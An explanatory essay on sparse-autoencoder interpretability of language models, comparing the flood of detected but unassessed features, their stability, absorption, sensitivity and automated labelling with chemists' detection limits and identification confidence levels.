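# When interpretability can detect far more internal features than anyone can assess

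## What interpretability finds, and why the findings outnumber the assessors

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One widely used method splits a language model's internal activity into a very large number of components, which researchers call features. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a city, a programming error or flattery. One hope is that some features will expose dangerous tendencies, such as deception, before those tendencies do harm.

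The method now finds millions of features, and researchers have examined almost none of them for relevance to safety. Regulators of food, drugs and water faced a similar imbalance in the second half of the twentieth century. Chemists learned to measure ever smaller traces of pesticides and other substances, but toxicologists still needed slow studies to determine whether a given trace could harm anyone. Regulators had to decide what to do about traces that had been detected but not yet assessed, and interpretability researchers can compare their own situation with those decisions.

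### What a feature is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In some layers, each number is the output of a single unit, or neuron. Most neurons respond to more than one thing, although early interpretability researchers hoped that each would respond to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who knew only that this neuron was active could not tell which of the four was present.

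A list of numbers can also be read as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The directions of these arrows seem to correspond to meanings more cleanly than single numbers do. A feature is a direction that an interpretability method picks out as standing for one thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an AI model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The model's activations move a long way in that direction when the text mentions the bridge, and a little way when it mentions other San Francisco landmarks. When several features are present at once, their arrows add together.

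A layer with *n* neurons can store more than *n* features by representing them as directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are close to right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.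 Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others appear faintly active too. This interference stays low when features are rare, because two overlapping features are seldom active together and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint activity.

Nobody knows how many features a real model holds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys theory in which the width a layer needs depends mainly on how many features are active at once. The width grows with nearly the square of that number if a single linear map has to recover the features, and roughly in proportion to it if a more sophisticated decoder is used. Neither result sets a low limit on the total number of features, and Google DeepMind (2024) thought it likely that a language model can detect millions or even billions of them. Shi and colleagues also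 warn that a trained network's features are usually unknown, so any method recovers only an estimate of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

The usual tool for making that estimate is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. The full set that one SAE learns is its dictionary. In slightly simplified notation, the reconstruction that Templeton and colleagues use is:

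$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, after a rescaling, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's attempt to reproduce it. $F$ is the number of entries in the dictionary. $d_i$, a column of the "decoder" matrix, is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on the token. $b$ is a fixed offset, the same for every token. The strengths come from a second formula:

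$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_i\cdot x + c_i)$$

$p_i$, a row of the "encoder" matrix, is a pattern that the SAE compares with the activations, and the offset $c_i$ shifts the result up or down. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature whose pattern is a poor match is simply off. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

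$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i\,\|d_i\|\,\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training tokens. The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstruction. The second term is a penalty that grows with feature activity, and $\lambda$ (5 in the Claude 3 Sonnet study) sets its weight. This penalty pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features. It includes the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the feature's arrow, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the arrows long.

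Later SAEs control the number of active features more directly. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength, while other groups keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features and set the rest to zero. None of these versions includes anything about meaning or harm in the loss. An SAE learns whatever directions help to reconstruct the activations with few active features. These directions are numbered but not labelled, so one for a dangerous tendency is listed in the same way as one for a comma.

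### The size of the pile

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues broke down a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues published a much larger study of Claude 3 Sonnet, although it covered only the model's middle layer. They trained three dictionaries of features. Some features in each were dead, meaning that they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens; the rest are live. The first two columns below come from their study. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that a person spends five minutes on each live feature and works 2,000 hours a year.

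| Dictionary entries | Dead share | Live features | Working years at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.03 million | 43 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 114 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | 489 |

Assessing the 11.7 million features in the largest dictionary at five minutes each would take nearly a million hours. A staff of a hundred would need almost five years to get through one layer of one model, and Anthropic replaces its models much faster than that. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their SAEs contain "too many features to inspect exhaustively".

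Bigger dictionaries need not have large shares of dead entries. Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that few entries died even in their largest dictionaries. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, adopted one of those changes and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs. These improvements add to the backlog because they leave more features to assess. With no dead entries, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would have taken about 1,400 working years to assess instead of 490.

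Each dictionary in the open collections of 2025 and 2026 is smaller than that one, but the collections contain many more dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, with SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five models and dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to one million entries. Four layers of each model have million-entry dictionaries, which alone hold about 20 million entries. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 32,000 to 128,000 entries per dictionary, which works out to about 37 million entries in total. Many layers have two dictionaries, and counting only the wider one, or just one if they are equally wide, gives about 23 million.

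Finding features has also become faster. The interpretability company Goodfire needed three billion activations to build an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that its engineers collected them in a single overnight run, and that a more naive approach would have taken about a week on the same hardware.

These totals overstate the number of distinct things to examine. SAEs trained on different layers of one model probably find many of the same features, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Larger dictionaries also split one feature into several. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Examining the eleven as a group would save time, but it is unclear how much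 time this would save across a whole dictionary. Even if nine in ten features were redundant, one person would still need 49 years to examine the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

An investigator with a worrying transcript doesn't need the whole dictionary and could look only at the active features, which numbered fewer than 300 on an average token in the Claude 3 Sonnet study. Anthropic worked this way when it used SAE features, among other tools, in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. But longer texts produce more activations. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, and many of the features are "boring" ones for syntax or particular words. Anthropic is testing whether it helps to average the activations over a whole turn of conversation before applying the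 SAE, which gives one set of active features per turn instead of one per token. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the per-token features.

### The same imbalance in chemistry

In *Numbers, Numbers Everywhere* (1998), Allan Felsot, an environmental toxicologist at Washington State University, described the chemists' version of this problem. He recalls that in the early 1950s, laboratories could detect pesticides in soil and plants at parts per million, and few could reach parts per billion. By the time he wrote, parts per billion were routine, parts per trillion were increasingly so, and parts per quadrillion were possible with sophisticated work. The instruments had improved by a factor of a million or more in under half a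 century. In Felsot's account, knowledge of what such amounts do to living things lagged behind. Toxicologists' methods had not improved in the same way, since they still had to dose animals and wait for the results.

Better instruments made the world look more contaminated. When chemists reported the weedkiller atrazine only at one part per billion or above, they found it in 1–2% of the midwestern American wells they sampled. When they lowered the reporting limit to 0.003 parts per billion, they found it in 46%. Felsot argues that the pesticide had probably been there all along, and he notes that every amount detected was below the drinking-water standard. He was writing as a critic of ever-stricter limits, so a reader may discount his view that most such traces are harmless, but the measurements do not depend on that view. Each improvement in instruments also tightened, in practice, laws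 that forbade any amount of a substance, as the Delaney Clause in US food law did for additives that cause cancer.

Larger dictionaries tend to have features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and compared the results with how often each word appeared in text like the SAE's training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With a million live features, that is about one part per million of the text. They expect that capturing a concept at one part per billion would take a dictionary with on the order of a billion live features. Assessing those features at five minutes each would take one person more than 40,000 working years.

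### Finding, naming and assessing harm

Chemists and interpretability researchers both go through three steps, which take very different amounts of effort. Finding means detecting something, such as a substance in a water sample or a direction in a model's activations. Naming means saying what it is. Assessing harm means learning what it does and under what conditions that would hurt someone.

Chemists often struggle to name the chemicals they detect. Felsot cites an estimate that at least 85% of the organic chemicals present in natural waters remain unidentified. Naming seems easier in interpretability, because a language model can read the passages on which a feature is active and write a short label. This is practical even for very large dictionaries of features, so every feature in a dictionary can have a label before anyone has assessed any of them.

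The third step still takes work on each feature, and five minutes would rarely be enough. Templeton and colleagues, for example, studied a feature that became active on a misspelled variable in a Python program. They found that it was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. After also testing division by zero and invalid inputs, they concluded that the feature stood for a broad range of errors in code. They then used steering to force the feature's activity up, which made the model report an error in correct code, and down, which made it ignore a real one. These tests established what the feature responds to and how it can affect the output, but not whether it matters for safety. Templeton and colleagues say that their study does not show any feature to be useful for safety.

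A recent release shows the gap between finding features and assessing them for harm. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at three sites in each of the 28 layers of a small Qwen model, in two dictionary sizes. Even counting only one sparsity setting, these dictionaries have nearly seven million entries. They did much the same for a larger model, with one dictionary size. To show that the features were useful, they looked for one that makes a model refuse requests. They ran a single refusal example through each model, kept the features that were active on at least five tokens, tried them all and chose the most effective. The published test of behaviour therefore covers one chosen feature per model. On one standard set of prompts, steering with the larger model's feature raised refusals of unsafe requests from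 69% to 95%, but also raised refusals of safe requests from 3% to 52%.

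## Detection: when a reported feature is really there, and when a real one is missed

Before assessing whether a feature is dangerous, researchers need some assurance that it is really there. A dictionary can contain features that reflect nothing the model learned, and it can lack a feature for something the model does represent. Chemists face the same two problems when testing for traces of a substance, so they work out a detection limit, the smallest amount that a given method can distinguish from none.

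### How chemists set a detection limit

Instruments seldom read exactly zero, even on a clean sample. Chemists therefore run blanks, which are samples that go through the whole procedure but should contain none of the substance, and record how much the readings vary. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) publishes the standard formula, which appears in IUPAC's *limit of detection*:

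$$x_L = \bar{x}_{b} + k\,s_{b}$$

Here $x_L$ is the smallest reading that counts as a detection, $\bar{x}_b$ is the average of the blank readings, and $s_b$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they scatter. The chemist chooses $k$ based on how sure they want to be, and usually picks 3. With $k = 3$, a clean sample exceeds the limit only 0.135% of the time if the blank readings follow a bell curve, according to the LibreTexts chapter *Detection Limits*.

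Suppose the blanks average 2.0 units, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit is 2.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 units. If each part per billion of a pesticide adds 0.5 units, the limit corresponds to 3 parts per billion. A laboratory that tested 100,000 clean samples would still report the pesticide in about 135 of them.

Misses are much more common near the limit. Readings for a sample that really contains 3 parts per billion scatter around the limit of 3.5 units, so half fall below it. If readings for contaminated samples have a standard deviation of 0.4 units, reducing misses to 0.135% as well requires an average reading of 4.7 units, which corresponds to 5.4 parts per billion. LibreTexts warns against treating the detection limit as a sharp line between what chemists can and cannot detect, as people often do in policy debates.

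Blanks cause another problem because they are often slightly contaminated. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to define its detection limit as the smallest amount that a laboratory could distinguish from zero with 99% confidence. In 2016 it replaced zero with the results of blanks. EPA's *Method Detection Limit* explains that it did so because, as detectors improve, contamination from the laboratory and its supplies can matter more than the instrument's sensitivity. Laboratories also test "spiked" samples, with a known small amount of the substance added. They calculate one limit from the blanks and another from the spiked samples, and use the higher.

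Even with these precautions, detection limits remain "highly controversial in practice" (Bzik, 2019, *Detecting the Detection Limit*). One common complaint, made in *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, is that limits based on repeated blanks from a single run are often too optimistic for a laboratory to reproduce in daily work.

A reading above the limit shows that something is there, but it may be a different substance that gives a similar signal. Chemists confirm the substance's identity separately, often with a mass spectrometer, which sorts ions (charged molecules and fragments) by mass. In its guidance, the European Commission asks for signals from at least two selected ions, and the ratio between the two signals must be within 30% of its expected value.

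### What could serve as a blank for an SAE

The closest thing to a blank is a language model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on such models, using the Pythia family of open research models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every parameter with a random number, preserving the average and spread of the originals. In another they kept the trained numbers that represent each token at the input and randomised the rest. They also used the models before any training. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

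They then sampled 100 features from each SAE and measured how well a language model could explain them. The language model read passages on which a feature was active, wrote an explanation, and used it to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were ones that activated the feature. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. But for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, and only the noise control scored near chance. A feature can therefore have a convincing explanation without reflecting anything the model learned.

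A random model is not a completely empty control. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, because any particular word is rare, and that a random network may largely preserve it. An SAE that learns a feature for one word in a random network has detected a real property of the text rather than the network.

The trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. Features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while most features in random models remained tied to one token or a few. Using this difference as a detection limit would require a cutoff that features from random models rarely pass, but that cutoff would also reject genuine features that respond to a single word.

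### Training the SAE again

Researchers can also retrain the SAE with a different "seed", which sets the random numbers that training starts from. A feature that reflects the model should reappear. In an early test in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two SAEs trained with different seeds on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the same text and settings but different seeds. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which means they were within about 46 degrees of each other. Two random directions would rarely be that close, because in a space with hundreds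 of dimensions they are almost always nearly at right angles. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

In the main experiment, 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. The rest fell in between. The shares depended heavily on the design of the SAE, as these results for the same layer and dictionary size show:

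| How the SAE limits active features | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the strongest 32 | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keeps the strongest 64 (main experiment) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keeps the strongest 80 | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

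"Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces, and it was lowest for the most stable design. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features in the main design were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones, which the explanation scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. Retraining therefore looks like a better check than a good explanation, although it requires at least one more training run.

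Unstable features tended to represent superficial patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to account for the lower activity of unstable features. However, that measurement averages over ordinary text, so deleting a feature that mattered only in some rare and dangerous situation would hardly change it.

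The number of stable features also depends on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the pattern that activates a feature and the direction it adds to the reconstruction must both match. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether matched features are active on the same tokens. In two of the three settings it studied, they largely were, with a typical correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match to the same feature. Matches based on direction alone therefore seem mostly sound.

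Their own results again varied with the settings. In SAEs for the smallest Pythia model, 64% of features were stable across three seeds when each token could have 64 active features, 56% when it could have 128, and only 3% when it could have 256. Most features in the last SAE were inactive or nearly so, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

Lim and colleagues also estimated stability from a single run by training a simple classifier on six statistics for each feature. The classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when features were ranked only by how often they were active. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The classifier worked almost as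 well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2, so a laboratory might be able to screen a large dictionary without retraining it.

### Testing many features at once

An error rate that is acceptable for one water sample becomes a problem when testing millions of features. Suppose a researcher tests features for a link to some behaviour, with the chemists' false-positive rate of 0.135%. If none of the 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were linked to the behaviour, the test would still flag almost 16,000 of them.

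Statisticians often handle this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among everything that a test selects. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did so with a technique called model-X knockoffs, which gives each feature a blank of its own. The task was to find features that help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The procedure had five steps:

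1. Record the activity of 512 features on 4,096 labelled sentences. These were the most active of the 32,768 features in an SAE for the smallest Pythia model.
2. For each feature, generate an artificial counterpart, its knockoff. The knockoffs mimic the correlations among the real features, but the procedure that generates them never uses the sentiment labels.
3. Fit one statistical model that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, real and artificial. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful columns towards zero.
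4. For each feature $j$, compute $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the real feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff.
5. Select every feature with $W_j$ at or above a cutoff $\tau$, the smallest value of $t$ that satisfies the following condition, where $q$ is the tolerated false discovery rate, here 10%:

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

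A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of features that lose by at least $t$ estimates how many useless ones win by at least $t$. The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features (25% of those tested) passed it. For the condition to hold, at most 11 features can have lost to their knockoffs by 0.158 or more.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could be real and still not help predict whether a reviewer liked a film. The 25% is better read as the share of very active features with a detectable link to one task.

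The 10% guarantee also applies to the average over many repetitions, and it holds only if the knockoffs imitate the real features well. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell curve, but SAE activity is never negative and is often exactly zero. A limit that matters more for safety is that the method needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar tested fewer than 2% of the dictionary and left out all the less active features.

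### Features that stay silent

The checks so far concern features that may not be real, but a real feature can also fail to activate when its subject is present. One cause is that features split in larger dictionaries, as the San Francisco feature split into eleven. If each new feature covers one part of the old subject, an investigator who watches only one will miss the rest.

A related problem, absorption, is harder to notice. A broad feature such as "mathematics" may fail to activate whenever a narrower one such as "algebra" is active. SAE training encourages this because it rewards representing each token with few features. If the direction for algebra also includes some of the direction for mathematics, the algebra feature can represent both. The mathematics feature still looks right on every passage where it is active, so reading those passages will not reveal the ones it missed.

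*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from SAEs of different sizes trained on the same data. In a dictionary of 512 entries, one feature responded to the prefix "a" and caught 96% of cases with "ab", 88% with "ap" and 99% with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, the corresponding feature caught only 24%, 34% and 39% of these. The larger dictionary had new features for the three longer prefixes. The direction of the new "ab" feature was roughly 0.85 times a pure "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, so it did part of what the "a" feature had done in the smaller dictionary.

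Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate in this way. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to the text that already activates it. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages, asked a language model to write ten new ones with the same properties, and counted how many activated the feature. To check whether poor imitations explained the failures, they showed people 62 generated passages that had not activated the feature. The judges rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

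In Google's first Gemma Scope collection, larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity: 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. Some features were much less sensitive than average. In one million-feature dictionary, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features with high explanation scores, of which 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages and 23 to a fifth or fewer. These figures cover only features that were fairly common and remained active on short excerpts. That filter excluded 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries and 51% in the smaller ones, so the sensitivity of most features in the largest dictionaries is unknown.

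SAE settings may be partly responsible for the problem. Peng and colleagues found that the broad "a" feature recovered in still larger dictionaries, which also allowed more active features. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest. Tian and colleagues likewise found that SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity at any given dictionary size. But allowing more active features made SAEs less stable in the seed experiments, at least in the design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, so a setting that reduces one kind of error can increase another.

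### Concepts with no feature at all

Some of what a model represents is missing from the dictionary. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Variance is a poor guide to importance, so the unexplained part could be mostly noise or could include something very important.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many areas of the city, but when Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A dictionary can still capture something that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City, but an investigator searching for a feature labelled "New York City"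 would find nothing.

As the Claude 3 Sonnet study found, whether a concept gets its own feature depends mainly on how often it appears. Later theory gives a reason to expect this. Peng and colleagues proved, under idealised assumptions, that a well-trained dictionary of $m$ entries contains feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature is present in a text, $M$ is the total number of true features, numbered from the most common to the rarest, and $C$ is a constant. A feature is safe from omission if it is common enough compared with everything too rare to fit in the dictionary. In their simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than this formula guarantees.

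A simpler model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) leads to the same order. If each feature is either present or absent, the best use of $N$ dictionary entries is to assign one to each of the $N$ most common features. Enlarging the dictionary then adds the next most common features.

This fails for features that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. The researchers trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that adding entries kept improving the result, with each entry covering a shorter arc. Dozens of entries could go to this one feature before the benefit levelled off. In a simulation where the most common feature behaved similarly but the benefit never levelled off, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because the rest of the entries went to ever finer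 slices of the common one.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. When the points in their small experiments also varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra entries levelled off early, which would make the problem mild. If the severe case does occur, the size of a dictionary is a poor indicator of how many rare concepts it covers.

The link to frequency is a problem for safety research because the behaviour that investigators most want to find may be rare in the SAE's training text. It is unclear whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in the model's, because the two were very similar for Claude 3 Sonnet. If it is the SAE's, researchers could improve their chances of finding a concept by adding text about it.

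### What a clean result shows

An investigator might run an SAE on a transcript and find no active feature with a label related to deception. A chemist who found no trace of a substance would report "not detected" with a detection limit, such as 3 parts per billion, but the investigator has no equivalent number. The dictionary may have no feature for this kind of deception, a narrower feature may have absorbed it, or the right feature may have failed to activate. The result shows only that any features with such labels were inactive on this transcript.

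Sensitivity tests could make the result more informative, because the generated passages work much like a laboratory's spiked samples. An investigator could report, for example, that a feature responds to 86% of passages written to activate it. This is practical for a subject that a writer can put into a text, but harder for a tendency of the model itself, such as deception, because the investigator would need examples in which the model is already known to be deceiving someone. Clean results from several dictionaries would be more reassuring than a clean result from one, but probably not by much for rare concepts, since the dictionaries would tend to leave out the same ones.

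### Whether a feature exists apart from the method

The comparison with chemistry has a weak point. A pesticide molecule is in the water whether or not anyone tests for it, and a better instrument will find the same molecule. Tian and colleagues, however, describe SAE features as "learned approximations of a model rather than intrinsic model components". If a feature appears with one seed and not with another, it may be that neither SAE made a mistake, since both may describe the activations equally well.

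Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial answer. Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each seed may lead to a different set. To test this explanation, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the real model may have other sources of instability too.

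A reproducible region is less useful than a reproducible feature, because an assessor who knows only that something lies within a large region has little to examine. The region is large for the unstable features in GPT-2, which by one measure spread over 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

A stronger reply is that some features exist independently of any particular SAE. Peng and colleagues assume that a model's activations are exact sums of a few features from a fixed set, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that the set is then essentially unique. No other suitable set can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features at a time, and any smaller set needs at least twice as many active features. They did not prove that real models satisfy the assumption, so they derived predictions from it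 and tested them on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single list of numbers.

About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Any two SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Results from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, mostly shared none. These figures are encouraging, but they come from models that do not generate text, and many features still depended on the dictionary's size or training data.

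Agreement between SAEs could also come from a shared bias. The SAEs in the GPT-2 experiment had the same design and received the same text in the same order. But they failed to agree on a random model, which counts against this worry because a bias in the design alone should have produced agreement there too. The comparison with a molecule seems fair for a feature that reappears across seeds, dictionary sizes and training texts, and that has no counterpart in a random model. Developers could publish the results of these checks alongside each feature, as laboratories report a detection limit with each measurement.

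## What a label on a feature tells, and how far to trust it

A feature can pass every check for being real even though nobody knows what it represents. Usually, a person or a language model then looks at what activates the feature and labels it. An investigator who searches a dictionary of features for "deception" is searching these labels, so a wrong label can hide a feature or raise a false alarm. Environmental chemists also have to name substances they have only partly identified, and they attach a confidence level to each name.

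### How chemists grade an identification

A modern mass spectrometer can measure the mass of an unknown molecule to within a few parts per million. Many molecules have nearly the same mass, though, and searching a large public database for one mass often returns thousands of candidates. Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry*, proposed five levels for reporting how far a chemist has got. Hollender, Schymanski and colleagues (2023), in *NORMAN guidance on suspect and non-target screening in environmental monitoring*, describe the levels roughly as follows:

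| Level | What the chemist can report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass | The mass measurement alone |
| 4 | A molecular formula | The pattern of lighter and heavier isotopes leaves only one possible formula |
| 3 | One or more tentative structures | The molecule's fragments fit, but similar structures would fit too |
| 2 | A probable structure | The fragments closely match a library record (2a), or other evidence rules out the alternatives (2b) |
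| 1 | A confirmed structure | The signal matches that of a reference standard, a known sample of the substance |

Most identifications stay at Level 3, according to Hollender and colleagues, and regulators currently require Level 1 before adding a newly identified substance to routine monitoring. Sometimes no reference standard exists. *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants* notes that Level 2 is often the best chemists can reach for substances that end up in food packaging unintentionally.

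A report has to state the confidence level because the name alone looks equally certain at every level. Hollender and colleagues give an example in which software ranked simazine, a well-known weedkiller, as the most likely match for an unknown signal. Simazine had the most publications and patents, but the correct answer was desethylterbutylazine, a more obscure compound that ranked third even though it fitted the measured fragments best. If a report had given only the name "simazine", readers could not have known that the identification was a guess.

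The scale depends on people applying it honestly and consistently. Hollender and colleagues say that many scientists seem tempted to upgrade a Level 3 identification to 2b. *The strength in numbers* reports a house dust trial in which even experienced laboratories used Levels 2 to 5 inconsistently. Alygizakis (2023) also points out that a level doesn't show why it was assigned. Some chemists now add a score between 0 and 1 that gives points for each kind of evidence.

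### How a language model writes and scores labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of labelling features automatically:

1. Run the model and its SAE on ten million tokens of varied text, and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active. Mark the tokens that activate it, and note how strongly.
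3. Show the excerpts to a second language model, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
4. Give this description to a scoring model, and test whether it helps to predict how the feature behaves on other text.

The labelling model has no examples to work from when a feature never activates on the sample text. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, an average of 15% in each layer never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. This fell to 1% when Paulo and colleagues used text more like the SAE's training data.

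Two of the scoring methods test whether a label predicts what activates the feature. In detection, the scoring model reads the label and a mixed set of excerpts, then picks out the excerpts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test. The tests catch different mistakes. For example, a label that names the right word but misses the context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

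A third method, intervention scoring, tests whether the label predicts what the feature does. Researchers force the feature up while the model writes, and compare the result with what it writes normally:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid t_{\text{steered}}) - \log p(z \mid t_{\text{normal}})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the label, $t_{\text{steered}}$ and $t_{\text{normal}}$ are the two texts, and $p(z \mid t)$ is the probability the scoring model assigns to the label given text $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. A positive score means the label fits the steered text better than the normal text. Very strong steering can make a model produce the same few words whatever the prompt. Such text is easy to describe, so scores are comparable only between interventions that change the model's next-token predictions by a similar amount.

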